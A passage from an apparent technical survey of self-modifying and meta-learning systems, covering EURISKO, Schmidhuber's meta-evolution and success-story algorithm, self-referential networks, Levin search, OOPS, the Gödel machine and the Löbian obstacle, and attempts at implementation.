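EURISKO's best-known success came in 1981, when it won a tournament of Traveller, a game in which players design fleets of spaceships. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, it designed its fleet "with some help from its inventor". Lenat put his share of the credit at about 60%. Ren and colleagues say that EURISKO depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the results and removed unproductive heuristics. Schmidhuber, a co-author, has an interest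 in the comparison, but Lenat's estimate is consistent with their account.

### Evolution applied to itself

Schmidhuber started with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a pool of candidates, scores them, and makes new ones from the best by changing them at random (mutation) or swapping pieces between them (crossover). In 1986 he worked with Dickmanns and Winklhofer on evolving Prolog programs to solve simple tasks, an approach now called genetic programming. The methods of mutation and crossover were crude and stayed the same as the programs evolved.

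Schmidhuber's diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning* (1987), proposed evolving both programs and the programs that create them. In this scheme, called meta-evolution, one pool holds ordinary programs and a second holds programs that make new programs out of old ones. Programs in the second pool earn reward when the programs they make do well. A third pool holds programs that modify those in the second, and so on without limit.

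Each new pool still needs a rule from above it, as does a loop that learns another loop's step size. Each pool also multiplies the number of trials needed on the actual task. If scoring one program takes a hundred programs from the level below, scoring a program takes 100 trials in the second pool, 10,000 in the third, and a million in the fourth.

The thesis also describes prototypical self-referential associating learning mechanisms (PSALMs), which replace the hierarchy with a single mechanism that learns from reward and operates on itself as well as on the task. Schmidhuber implemented a small self-extending language on this principle and put it under pressure to organise itself. According to the thesis's abstract, the few results showed no concrete case of self-reference, and the computers available were far too weak to make one likely. The abstract mentions no implementation of meta-evolution.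 In his 1994 technical report, Schmidhuber calls meta-evolution an algorithmic scheme and concedes that the single-level designs of 1987 had no convincing way to work out which change deserved the credit for a reward.

A separate paper, *Meta-Genetic Programming*, put the idea of evolving the operators into practice. Its operators are themselves tree-shaped programs that evolve alongside the programs they modify, and a population of operators can also act on itself. The test task was parity, which asks whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. If the operators make all programs alike, evolution has nothing to select from, so the language the operators are written in has to preserve variety.

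Schmidhuber's 2017 slides call his 1987 thesis the first concrete design for recursively self-improving AI, and his 2020 post describes a 1987 paper with colleagues as probably the first on genetic programming for programs of unlimited size in a universal language. The qualifiers in these claims matter because Nichael Cramer had evolved small programs in 1985, and EURISKO, which Lenat conceived in 1976 and described in print in 1983, already edited its own heuristics. The thesis itself names EURISKO as a source of ideas. The thesis was new in combining a universal language with levels of learning that need no human judge, though in 1987 that combination existed almost entirely on paper.

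### A learned rule for synapses

A few years later, Bengio, Bengio and Cloutier, working in Montreal, made more progress with a much more modest goal. A synapse is the connection between two neurons in the brain, and it grows stronger or weaker with experience. Their paper *Learning a synaptic learning rule* (1991) expresses the rule for that change as a function with adjustable parameters. The function uses only information available at the synapse, and many neurons share it.

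A simple rule of this kind, for a connection from a neuron with activity $x$ to one with activity $y$, would be

$$\Delta w = \theta_0 + \theta_1 x + \theta_2 y + \theta_3\, xy.$$

If only $\theta_3$ is nonzero, this is the psychologist Donald Hebb's rule, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together. Other values give other rules. *Learning a synaptic learning rule* considers gradient descent and genetic algorithms for finding the parameters. Later experiments included learning Boolean functions, which turn several yes-or-no inputs into one yes-or-no output, and a circuit modelled on conditioning in the sea slug *Aplysia*.

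Because all the connections share one rule, its four parameters can govern ten connections or ten million. Four numbers can store almost nothing about the answer to a particular task, so a search that finds good values has probably found a procedure for learning. The claim that the thesis predates this work is correct. *Generalization of a Parametric Learning Rule* (Bengio, Bengio and colleagues, 1993) cites a first technical report from 1990, three years after the thesis. But the two projects differ in kind. In the later one, $\theta$ is fixed once the outer search ends, and nothing the network does can alter the search that chose it. The learned update rules of DiscoRL have the same structure.

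### The success-story algorithm

Unlike the PSALMs, Schmidhuber's 1994 system had a definite method for assigning credit, an acceptance test that he and his colleagues later called the success-story algorithm.

The system's program is a row of numbered cells, each with a list of probabilities, one for every instruction that might go there. To act, the system draws an instruction from the current cell's list, draws any arguments from the lists of the cells that follow, and executes the result. All probabilities are equal at first, so it starts by running random code. One special instruction raises a chosen probability and scales down the rest of that cell's list. For example, if 19 instructions are equally likely, halving the probabilities of eighteen lowers each from 1/19 to 1/38 and raises the chosen one to 10/19. The system draws this special instruction from the same lists as the others,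 so it can also change how often, and where, it modifies itself. No probability may fall below 0.001, so some exploration always remains.

The system lives one unbroken life. It has no separate training runs, nobody resets its environment, and the time it spends on learning counts against it. Changes survive or disappear as follows:

1. Before altering a list of probabilities, the system saves the old list on a stack, together with the time and the total reward so far.
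2. It may make several changes in a row, and it closes the group with an instruction of its own choosing. Testing waits until then, because two changes may help together although each does harm alone, and because reward may come late.
3. After every later instruction, the system works out the reward per time step since the start of each group still on the stack.
4. If the newest group does not have a higher rate than the one before it, the system restores the old probabilities and repeats the comparison with the next group down.

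If $R(t)$ is the total reward up to time $t$, and the surviving groups began at times $v_1 < v_2 < \dots$, the condition is

$$\frac{R(t)}{t} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_1)}{t-v_1} < \frac{R(t)-R(v_2)}{t-v_2} < \dots$$

Suppose a system has earned a total reward of 40 by time 100. It made one change at time 50, when its total was 15, and another at time 80, when its total was 30. Its reward per unit time is 40/100 = 0.40 over its whole life, 25/50 = 0.50 since the first change, and 10/20 = 0.50 since the second. The rate since the second change is no higher than the rate since the first, so the system undoes the second change and keeps the first. If the total at time 80 had been 28, the rate since the second change would have been 12/20 = 0.60, and the system would have kept both changes.

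The system can later undo a change it has kept. Suppose that in this second case only 5 more units of reward arrive by time 120. The rate since time 50 is now 30/70, about 0.429, and the rate since time 80 is 17/40, or 0.425. Because the rate since the later change is now the lower of the two, the system undoes that change. Undoing a change also takes time, which lowers every rate a little and can lead the system to undo the next change too.

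### What the experiment measured

Schmidhuber tried the system on an array of 30 variables, all initially zero. Every 1,000 time steps, the system received one unit of reward for each variable whose value equalled its position in the array, and the variables were reset to zero. Variable 0 started out correct, so the reward ranged from about 1 for doing nothing to 30. Only one of the 19 instructions could write to the array, and the system had no information about which one.

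The run lasted a billion steps, about half a day on a workstation of the time. The average reward stayed at about 1.4 with the probability-changing instructions disabled, but with them enabled it reached 10.5 after ten million steps and 23.7 by the end. All 30 variables were right for the first time after 286,918 rewards.

This is fairly clear evidence that the system learns, but weaker evidence that it learns to *learn*. Disabling the self-changing instructions removes the system's only way of changing its program, so the comparison is between a system that learns and one that hardly can. Testing whether the system learns to learn would require a third system that can change its behaviour but not the probabilities of its self-changing instructions. Schmidhuber did not compare the system with any other learner, and he wrote that he meant the experiments to illustrate how it works, not to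 impress.

Other observations do suggest that the changes affected the learning process. The system altered its probabilities 36,729 times in the first million steps, 9,045 times in the second, and about 4,000 times per million after ten million steps. Of the 167 changes on the stack at one point, five had altered the probability of the probability-raising instruction at a single cell, and eight had altered the probability of ending a group of changes. Progress also came in bursts. After first getting 21 variables right, the system went nearly 100 million steps without improving on that record, then set four new records within 20 million. Schmidhuber attributes such bursts to a discovery that made further discoveries easier. The bursts fit that explanation, but an ordinary random search can also stall and then find several improvements close together.

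By 1997, Schmidhuber and his colleagues had tried self-modifying policies on a harder problem involving two agents, two keys and two doors. Schmidhuber reports that the time per trial fell from 300,000 steps to 5,000.

### How a lucky run misleads the test

The test measures what happened after a change, which the change may not have caused. Suppose a system earns 0.4 units per step and has 40 units at time 100. It then makes a change that lowers its average earnings by 0.1 per step. By luck, it earns 6 units in the next ten steps, a rate of 0.6, so the change passes the test. At time 110 the system makes a good change that adds 0.4 per step, and by time 210 it has earned another 70 units.

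The rates at that point are 0.55 over the whole life, 0.69 since the bad change and 0.70 since the good one. They rise in the required order, so both changes stay. Without the bad change the system would be getting 0.8 per step instead of 0.7, but the good change keeps the bad one from being removed, because the rate since the bad change at time 100 includes the gains from the good one. The system cannot remove the bad change from the stack without first removing the good one.

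Trends outside the system cause the same trouble. If rewards rise steadily for reasons unrelated to the learner, the reward rate since a later moment is always higher than the rate since an earlier one, so the system keeps every change, including useless ones. If rewards fall steadily, the system undoes good changes along with bad. Its guarantee holds in any environment because it covers only the order of the measured rates, not what caused them.

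Schmidhuber acknowledges that a system with one life and no outside knowledge never has proof that a change caused more reward, and that a change that looks useful may be a fluke. He does not think flukes are fatal, because later useful changes usually outweigh them and the system can always reverse an old change by making a new one. In his experiments, the test rarely undid any but the ten most recent groups of changes. He takes this as a sign that a short stack would be enough, but the same stability would protect a harmful change made early. His dissatisfaction with statistical evidence later led him to the Gödel machine, which requires a proof.

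### A network that can rewrite every weight

Between the thesis and the success-story algorithm, Schmidhuber tried the same idea in a neural network. In an ordinary network, the activations (its signals) change from moment to moment, and a separate algorithm changes the weights. The self-referential weight matrix of 1992–1993 is a recurrent network, one that feeds its activations back into itself, with extra inputs and outputs for handling its own weights.

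Every connection has a binary address. One set of outputs picks an address to read, and the weight found there arrives as an input at the next step. Another set picks an address to write to, and one further output, $\Delta$, gives the size of the change:

$$w_{ij} \leftarrow w_{ij} + \Delta\; g\big(\lVert \mathrm{adr}(w_{ij}) - m\rVert^2\big).$$

Here $m$ is the address the network outputs, and $g$ is a smooth function that is 1 at zero distance and nearly 0 elsewhere. In a network with four connections, addressed 00, 01, 10 and 11, the outputs $m = (1, 0)$ and $\Delta = 0.3$ add 0.3 to the third weight and barely change the others. A million connections need only 20 address outputs. The network also receives its own errors as inputs, which it needs to find a better way of responding to them. The connections that produce $m$ and $\Delta$ have addresses too, so the network can change how it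 changes its weights.

After each training sequence, gradient descent adjusts the *initial* value of every weight to reduce the total error over the sequence. This requires $g$ to be smooth, but a smooth $g$ can still be nearly flat away from its peak. Its slope there is then nearly zero, so gradient descent gets almost no information about whether changing a different connection would have been better. Schmidhuber (1993) left experiments for future work in *An 'Introspective' Network That Can Learn to Run Its Own Weight-Change Algorithm*. Two years later he judged the approach unsatisfactory because it has local minima and needs training sequences that can be repeated exactly.

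Schmidhuber called the network the first with potential control over all of its adaptive parameters. He specified "all" because Möller and Thrun in 1990, and Schmidhuber himself, had already built pairs of networks in which one network changes the other's weights. In those pairs, some weights could change only through gradient descent.

A practical version came in 2022 from Kazuki Irie, Imanol Schlag, Róbert Csordás and Schmidhuber. They dropped the addresses. At each step the weight matrix $W$ turns its input into an ordinary output plus two vectors, $k$ and $q$, and a step size $\beta$. Leaving out some scaling functions, the update is

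$$W \leftarrow W + \beta\,(Wq - Wk)\,k^{\top}.$$

If $k$ has length 1, this moves the matrix's response to $k$ a fraction $\beta$ of the way towards its response to $q$. A single update can therefore change every weight at once, whereas the 1993 network changed them one at a time. Since $W$ also produces $k$, $q$ and $\beta$, it still determines its own changes. Gradient descent again sets the initial values. Irie and colleagues tested the design on recognising new kinds of images from a few examples and on playing several procedurally generated games, and described its performance as competitive. So self-reference works in a network of useful size, but these results do not show that it is better than simpler ways of learning to learn.

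### Learning in the activations

A network can also learn while its weights stay fixed. Take a single unit with activation $h$ that has to predict a number $y$. One step of gradient descent on the loss $\tfrac12(h-y)^2$, with a step size of 0.1, gives

$$h \leftarrow h - 0.1\,(h-y) = 0.9\,h + 0.1\,y.$$

The right-hand side describes a recurrent unit with fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Its activation stores what it has learned so far, and its weights define the update rule. Training those two weights across many tasks amounts to choosing a step size. A larger network can represent much more elaborate rules.

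In 2001 Sepp Hochreiter, a former student of Schmidhuber, used gradient descent to train the weights of an LSTM network on many sequences of examples, each drawn from a different function. The weights then stayed fixed, and the network learned new functions through its activations alone. According to Schmidhuber, the functions it could learn included all quadratic functions of two variables. In his slides he describes the learned method as faster than backpropagation, the usual way of computing gradients in a neural network.

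Prior knowledge probably accounts for much of that speed. A quadratic function of two variables has six coefficients, so six well-placed, noise-free examples determine it completely if the learner is already restricted to quadratic functions. The LSTM was trained only on quadratics, while backpropagation in a general network starts without that restriction. The same trade-off between speed and generality applies to the agent that practises walking to goals on a circle. Like the LSTM, RL², the learned policy that struggled with reversed controls, learns in its activations.

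In 2020, Louis Kirsch and Schmidhuber looked for more general learning rules by making many parts of an LSTM share the same few weights, much as Bengio and colleagues had shared one rule among many synapses. The learning algorithm then has few parameters but many activations. According to Schmidhuber, such networks learned algorithms that calculated no gradients and still worked on new datasets, and they could also learn to carry out backpropagation.

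### What stays fixed when the levels collapse

The 1994 system and the self-referential networks get rid of the endless stack of levels because their rule for making changes can also change itself.

But something else has to create the first version of a program that changes itself. Schmidhuber chose the 1994 system's instructions, its equal starting probabilities and the floor of 0.001. In the 1993 and 2022 networks, gradient descent finds the initial weights, and the networks cannot change how it does so.

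In 2022 Kirsch and Schmidhuber tried to remove that outer gradient descent. Their networks modify themselves as they work on standard control tasks and bandit problems, where an agent must find which of several levers gives the most reward. The only outside influence is a rule that gives more computing time to versions that have earned more reward. They report that the networks learned the tasks and also got better at modifying themselves. This small outer loop still ranks versions by a reward that people defined.

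Something has to do this ranking, because a program that can change itself in any way can also make itself worse. Schmidhuber's 1994 system could not rewrite its own acceptance test. If it could have, a random change might eventually have switched the test off, and nothing would then have undone that change or any harmful one after it.

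## Rewriting one's own code after a proof: the Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine changes its own code only after proving that the change will be useful, whereas the success-story algorithm tests a change by the reward that follows it. The Gödel machine can rewrite any of its code this way, including the part that looks for proofs. It finds proofs with a much older method for finding programs.

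### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Leonid Levin stated that one search method is, in a certain sense, the best possible for every problem whose solutions are easy to check. As Schmidhuber (2003) describes it in *The New AI*, the method gives every program $q$ a probability $P(q)$ and starts with a time limit of $T = 1$. It runs each program for less than $P(q)\,T$ steps, including the time to check the answer. If no program solves the problem, it doubles $T$ and starts again.

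A common choice is $P(q) = 2^{-L}$ for a program of $L$ bits, so each added bit halves a program's share of the time. PowerPlay divides its time among candidates the same way.

A 20-bit program gets about a millionth of $T$. If it needs 1,000 steps, the search finds it only once $T$ passes $1{,}000 \times 2^{20}$, or about a billion. The earlier, shorter rounds can at most double the total, so a computer that executes a billion steps per second finds the program in a second or two. With the same running time, a 40-bit program takes about 13 days to find. A 60-bit program, which is shorter than eight characters of text, takes about 37,000 years.

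The method is nevertheless "asymptotically optimal". If the best program $p$ needs $f(k)$ steps for a problem of size $k$, the search needs at most a fixed multiple of

$$\frac{f(k)}{P(p)}.$$

The factor $1/P(p)$ does not depend on $k$, so as problems get larger, the search time grows at the same rate as the best program's running time. Computer scientists write this as $O(f(k))$, which leaves the factor out.

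Suppose a programmer has a method that takes $n^2$ steps on an input of size $n$, and an unknown program could do the job in $n$ steps. If the unknown program is 20 bits long, searching for it saves time only on inputs larger than about a million. If it is 1,000 bits long, the input must be larger than $10^{301}$, and no such input will ever exist. Schmidhuber puts the typical constant in search methods like this far above $10^{1000}$, and a program of about 415 characters is enough to reach that figure. He writes that such methods may be viewed as "academic exercises" showing how little the notation can mean in practice.

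Hutter's method uses proofs to replace the large multiplying factor with a large additive constant. It searches all proofs, in order of length, for ones that show a program is correct and give a limit on its running time. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running the program with the best limit proved so far. People fixed the proof search in advance, so the method can never make it faster.

### Reusing earlier programs

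Levin's search starts from scratch on every problem. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS), from 2002, works through problems in sequence and stores each solution in memory that later programs can read but not alter. A new program can call an old one, or copy it and edit the copy.

Suppose 15 of the 20 bits in the earlier example repeat a stored program, and an instruction to call that program takes 4 bits. The new program needs 9 bits, and its share of the time rises by a factor of 2,048. Levin's rule would find it when $T$ reaches about half a million instead of a billion.

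OOPS spends half its time on programs that begin with the most recent stored solution. It tests these only on the new problem, because that beginning already solves all the earlier ones. It spends the other half on programs with any beginning, in case the latest solution is a poor starting point, and tests these on every problem so far. A program can also change the probabilities of its own possible continuations while the search is still building it, so useful code can redirect the search. This makes OOPS a meta-learner as well.

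OOPS is guaranteed to find a solution that takes $t$ steps and has probability $P$ within about $8t/P$ steps, with no hidden constant. The factor $1/P$ remains, but it is now explicit, and past solutions can reduce it. If they don't help, the search takes at most about eight times $t/P$ steps, where $P$ is the solution's initial probability.

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for $k$ disks takes $2^k - 1$ moves. OOPS first learned to write $k$ ones followed by $k$ twos, which took about 0.3 days on an ordinary PC. Within a few more days, it found a program that solves the puzzle for any number of disks. Schmidhuber ran this program on up to 30 disks, which take about a billion moves. OOPS had reused part of its solver for ones and twos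 to help rewrite its search procedure. The reuse worked, but Schmidhuber had chosen the first task to teach the system something about recursion, which the puzzle also needs. He had also written the instructions from which OOPS built its programs.

Levin's search and OOPS both need solutions they can check quickly, which rules out many problems in reinforcement learning. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial $n$, the left box holds $100n$ francs and the right box $2^n$. The left box is better in each of the first nine trials, so a search that tests strategies on those trials will choose it. In the tenth, the right box holds 1,024 francs and the left only 1,000. To switch boxes in time, the agent must predict rewards it has not yet seen. A strategy's value may also depend on the agent's whole life, which leaves time to test only one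 strategy. A proof about a program's future rewards could replace such a test.

### The parts of a Gödel machine

A Gödel machine runs two programs side by side. One is a solver that deals with the environment, and any existing method will do, such as an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The other looks for proofs that a rewrite would pay. The machine has a single life of $T$ steps, and its usual goal is

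$$u(s, Env) = \mathbb{E}_\mu\Big[\sum_{\tau = \text{now}}^{T} r(\tau)\;\Big|\; s, Env\Big],$$

the expected reward from now until the end of its life, given its own state $s$ and the state of the environment. The probability distribution $\mu$, which describes how the environment behaves, may be unknown, but it belongs to a set $M$ that the designer specifies.

The proof searcher starts from axioms, statements that it may use without proving them. Besides the standard rules of arithmetic and probability, these cover:

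- **Hardware.** How each instruction changes the machine's memory. One axiom might state that the pointer to the next instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps.
- **Rewards and costs.** Which inputs count as reward, and what each instruction costs.
- **Environment.** What the designer assumes about the world, including the set $M$.
- **Initial code.** What is in memory at the start, including the proof searcher and the axioms themselves. This is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing its own text.
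- **Utility.** The goal $u$.

The proof searcher runs short programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs, and it divides its time among them by Levin's rule. Searching through all proofs in order of length takes time that grows exponentially with the proof's length, but a short program can write some very long proofs quickly.

A technique can extend a proof only by adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or recording the contents of part of the machine's memory at a certain time. These restrictions keep invalid steps out, so verifying a proof is trivial. Recording memory also lets proofs use what the machine has observed since it started.

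The searcher is looking for a target theorem about a candidate rewrite, a program that Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*. For some moment $t_1$ in the near future, the theorem states that

$$u[\text{switch on at } t_1] \;>\; u[\text{switch off at } t_1].$$

If the switch is on, the candidate takes over at $t_1$; otherwise the present program keeps searching. When a proof ends in such a theorem, a routine checks that enough time remains before $t_1$, sets the switch, waits for $t_1$ to pass and runs the candidate. The candidate may overwrite everything except a few cells reserved for hardware, such as the clock.

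Some rewrites need only a short proof. Suppose the initial solver is one of Hutter's methods, which begins with an enormous set-up phase that earns no reward, and the axioms state that pressing a certain lever always brings the maximum reward. A short proof then shows that the machine should abandon the set-up and press the lever. In such a world, the machine may also delete its proof searcher. Other rewrites might change how much time the searcher gets, or add proven theorems to the axioms so that later proofs are shorter. A machine with a hundred-year lifetime might prove that it should spend ten of those years building faster hardware.

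### The optimality theorem

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine carries out has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce a different one. This addresses the worry that, by accepting the first rewrite that beats its present program, the machine might miss a better one that turns up soon afterwards.

Leaving the switch off means continuing to search, so the utility of "off" includes the benefit of every rewrite the searcher would find later. Proving that "on" is better therefore means comparing the candidate with all of those later rewrites.

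For example, suppose a machine earns 1 unit per step and has 1,000 steps left. Candidate A would earn 1.2 units per step but delete the searcher, so switching to it now is worth 1,200. If the searcher would find candidate B, which earns 1.5 units per step, after 100 more steps, then waiting is worth $100 + 900 \times 1.5 = 1{,}450$. The target theorem for A is therefore false, so the machine cannot prove it from true axioms. If finding B would take 700 steps, waiting is worth only 1,150, and switching to A is the right choice.

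The same comparison covers rewrites of the searcher. If a rewrite would bring more reward at first but ruin the machine's ability to improve later, that loss lowers the utility of switching it on. One theorem therefore replaces the endless levels of meta-learning in Schmidhuber's 1987 thesis.

To prove that A is better in this example, the machine needs an upper limit on what its own search would achieve if it continued, without running that search. It only has to prove which value is higher, not calculate either one exactly. That may be easy when the gain is obvious and very hard when both candidates are good.

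"Globally optimal" is also a relative term. The theorem compares a rewrite with what this particular searcher would otherwise find, not with every possible program, so a poor searcher sets a low standard. The theorem also takes the utility function as given and depends on the axioms, which can be consistent and still false. For example, a machine whose axioms state that it never rains might prove that it should leave its circuits uncovered. The theorem doesn't specify how often the machine will improve, and it holds even for a machine that never finds a proof and so never rewrites itself.

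### Improvements that have no proof

Gödel's 1931 theorem implies that some useful rewrites may be impossible to prove useful from the machine's axioms, even with unlimited time. A real machine must also skip any rewrite whose proof needs more time or memory than it has left. Schmidhuber accepts both limits and notes that people can use the theory of what programs cannot decide to design environments and utility functions for which no target theorem has a proof.

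He replies that if a rewrite has no proof of its usefulness, "then humans cannot do much either". Humans cannot prove such a rewrite useful, but they adopt most improvements without a proof. The DeepMind team kept Disco103 because agents that learned from it scored well on many games. Nobody has proved that it will do well on the next game, so a machine that required such a proof would have had to reject it. A fair comparison should therefore include learners that act on evidence, because they can use improvements that the Gödel machine has to ignore.

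Schmidhuber's better reply is that limited rewrites are easier to justify than complete ones. He imagines an agent with an empty fridge at 8:00 p.m., when the shops close at 8:30. It has no time to work out the best route, but it may be able to prove that leaving now is better than staying at home. It can work out the details of the route and of tomorrow's plans later.

### Axioms about the environment

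Even the proof about the shop needs axioms stating that shops open until 8:30 will sell food to someone who arrives at 8:15. But the theory doesn't require a complete description of the world. $M$ could contain every computable probability distribution, which assumes little more than that some program can calculate the odds. Schmidhuber argues that any assumption a scientist can state in a paper can also serve as an axiom. If the world is not computable, the machine may still find a useful proof about it, as physicists do with real numbers.

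But the machine can prove little from weak axioms. For any two ways of behaving that differ in their actions, one computable environment rewards the first and another rewards the second, so a proof that one is better needs either a narrower set of environments or weights that make some more likely than others. Schmidhuber suggests his Speed Prior, which gives low probability to environments that take a long time to compute. The comparison then depends on weights that a person chose. Stronger axioms allow more proofs but are more likely to be wrong, and the machine has no rule for giving up an axiom that observations contradict. Schmidhuber says that a contradiction need not arise if the axioms only ever give probabilities below one.

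*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes a related problem. Traditional theories of rational action place the agent outside its environment, where it can model every detail. A real agent is part of the world, so its model must fit inside the world it describes, and the agent must reason about itself as a physical object within it. The Gödel machine partly meets this requirement because its axioms describe its own hardware and code, but in the basic version they describe hardware that never fails. Schmidhuber calls a version with error-prone hardware perhaps the most realistic. In that version, proofs show only that statements hold with some probability.

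### Löb's theorem and successors

A different objection concerns whether the old program can prove that later rewrites will be good. If a rewrite leaves a proof searcher in place, the new program will make further rewrites, each based on a new proof.

Let $S$ be a consistent formal system that includes arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$S$ proves $\varphi$". Anyone who relies on $S$ accepts that if $S$ proves a statement, the statement is true: $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. Martin Löb proved in 1955 that $S$ itself can establish this only for statements it can already prove:

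$$\text{if } S \text{ proves } (\Box\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } S \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

Take $\varphi$ to be $0 = 1$. If $S$ could prove that all its theorems are true, it would prove in particular that $\Box(0=1) \to 0=1$. By Löb's theorem it would then prove $0 = 1$, so it would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove that all its theorems are true.

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), showed what this means for programs that build other programs. They called the difficulty the Löbian obstacle:

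1. A program takes an action only after proving in $S$ that the action is safe.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule, with the same $S$, but finds proofs faster.
3. It cannot work out in advance which actions the successor will take. It can only use the fact that $S$ will have proved each of them safe.
4. To show that the successor is safe, it therefore needs the general statement "if $S$ proves that an action is safe, then the action is safe".
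5. By Löb's theorem, $S$ proves this only for actions that it can already prove safe one by one.

The program therefore cannot approve a successor that reasons exactly as it does, although an outsider who relies on $S$ would approve the successor at once.

Schmidhuber's machine does not have to follow these steps literally. Its target theorem compares two amounts of expected reward and does not require future proofs to be correct. If a rewrite deletes the searcher, as in the world with the lever, there are no future proofs, so the obstacle does not arise.

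The argument for a rewrite again needs the step from "$S$ proves it" to "it is true" when the rewrite's benefit depends on later rewrites. One of Schmidhuber's examples is a change that doubles the speed of part of the proof searcher, which he says may be easy to justify. A faster searcher makes its rewrites sooner, but this helps only if those rewrites are improvements, and the only reason to believe they are is that $S$ will have proved it. The machine might avoid that step in special cases, for example if all the time saved goes to the solver and the searcher's proofs arrive exactly when they would have anyway.

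Schmidhuber answers a similar question about destructive later changes by saying that the machine makes its first change only if that change is provably useful for all future changes too. This correctly describes what the target theorem requires, but the Löbian obstacle is a reason to doubt that the machine can often meet the requirement. The obstacle doesn't refute the optimality theorem, which concerns only rewrites the machine has proved useful, but it may mean that the theorem applies to few rewrites.

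A finite lifetime makes the problem easier in principle, because the machine could go through every proof that its successor would have time to write. But going through them one at a time would take at least as long as the successor's own search, and the machine would have to finish before switching to the successor.

### Proposed repairs

The simplest repair gives each successor a weaker system. Let $S_1$ be a starting system $S_0$ plus an axiom stating that everything $S_0$ proves is true. Let $S_2$ extend $S_1$ in the same way, and so on. A program that uses $S_{10}$ can approve a successor that uses $S_9$. After ten such steps, the successor uses $S_0$ and can approve no further successors this way, so the repair is poorly suited to a machine meant to improve itself without limit.

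Yudkowsky and Herreshoff proposed a scheme called parametric polymorphism, which hides the countdown. The system contains a symbol $\kappa$ for an unspecified number. A program can use what its successor proves about $\kappa$, but only with $\kappa - 1$ in place of $\kappa$. Every generation can then use the same system, because the system doesn't specify how many levels remain. According to *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism*, such an agent never discovers anything about $\kappa$ and can always "tile", or approve a successor of its own kind. The same discussion reports provable tiling first for agents that seek only a good enough result, and then for agents that improve on some fallback policy, but not for agents that seek the best possible strategy. The Gödel machine looks most like the agents with a fallback policy, since it compares each rewrite with carrying on as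 before.

Letting a system rely freely on its own future proofs causes the opposite problem. In 2014 Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares described an agent that must press a button at some point. At each step it reasons that it can safely wait, because its later self will either press the button or have a proof that a still later self will, so it never presses the button. They called this the procrastination paradox. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, their research agenda for MIRI, includes the wider problem of reasoning about a more capable successor under the name Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

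Designers could also keep the proof system and its checker fixed and let the machine rewrite only the rest. The machine then never has to justify its proof system, because people have done so. Such a machine may still be very capable, but this design gives up the idea that the machine can revise every part of its software.

Recent work on the Löbian obstacle drops the demand for certainty. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove, but an agent might act on a high probability that its successor's conclusions are right. Armstrong did not show that such agents would approve successors like themselves. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility, using several versions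 of updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it made its observations.

Their result relies on an assumption about how well the agent can predict its own future choices. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* relaxes this assumption and finds that an error in those predictions adds an error of the same size to the final guarantee, so small errors do not grow. But the agent still has to learn to predict itself with an error that shrinks to zero for every self-modification it might consider.

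The probabilistic repair may not help the Gödel machine as Schmidhuber designed it. The machine's utility function already contains probabilities, but it rewrites its code only after proving a statement about them, so Löb's theorem still applies to that proof. Using the repair would mean replacing the proof requirement with a test that accepts strong evidence.

### Attempts to build one

Bas Steunebrink worked on an implementation with Schmidhuber at IDSIA, and they presented *A Family of Gödel Machine Implementations* (Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2011) at a conference. Muehlhauser (2013) interviewed Steunebrink about the work's progress in *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*. Steunebrink's design had a solver, a searcher and a scheduler that divided time between them, and the searcher could read and change the code of all three.

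Steunebrink had written a programming system called Sleight for this purpose. It runs programs on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, and lets them inspect and change their own code, their variables and the list of procedures they are currently executing. It splits the work into tiny blocks and allows an interruption between any two, which gave about 50 million opportunities to interrupt per second on an ordinary desktop computer. By default, a process stops while another examines it, so its state can't change during the examination. A process can easily break itself, but it cannot crash the virtual machine.

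Older designs for self-inspecting programs used a tower of interpreters (programs that run other programs), each running the one below it. To change how it ran, a program had to move up a level, and in theory the tower had no top. Sleight uses a single interpreter, a design Steunebrink called a "reflective bungalow", and keeps the states of the imagined levels on a stack.

He considered the technical problem of inspecting and changing a running program at any moment solved, but not the problem of proofs. The team was still working on a description of how Sleight runs programs that a program running in Sleight could reason about. He expected it to be interesting to see how well existing theorem provers would work, because they are usually designed to reason about things that don't change, and here they would have to reason about a system that included the running prover itself. He also named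 Löb's theorem as a possible obstacle.

Steunebrink doubted that a team could program a Gödel machine, start it and then just wait. He thought that people might have to raise such systems more like children, testing and correcting them along the way. He was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program through experience.

As of October 2026, nobody has published a full Gödel machine, one that proves target theorems about its own running code and uses them to keep improving in a realistic environment. Newer systems use the name but don't require proofs. *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, by Wang, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues, calls its system an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine, but the system chooses among changes to a coding agent by testing them on benchmarks instead of proving that they help.

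## Rewriting one's own code after a test

Newer self-modifying systems keep changes that do well in tests, without requiring a proof. Many of these systems are coding agents, which are language models with tools for reading, writing and running code. Suppose such an agent gains a tool for running a project's tests. The agent may improve, or it may do worse because the model's training did not prepare it to use the tool. To prove that the tool helps, a Gödel machine would need axioms describing how a huge neural network will respond to it, and nobody knows how to write them.

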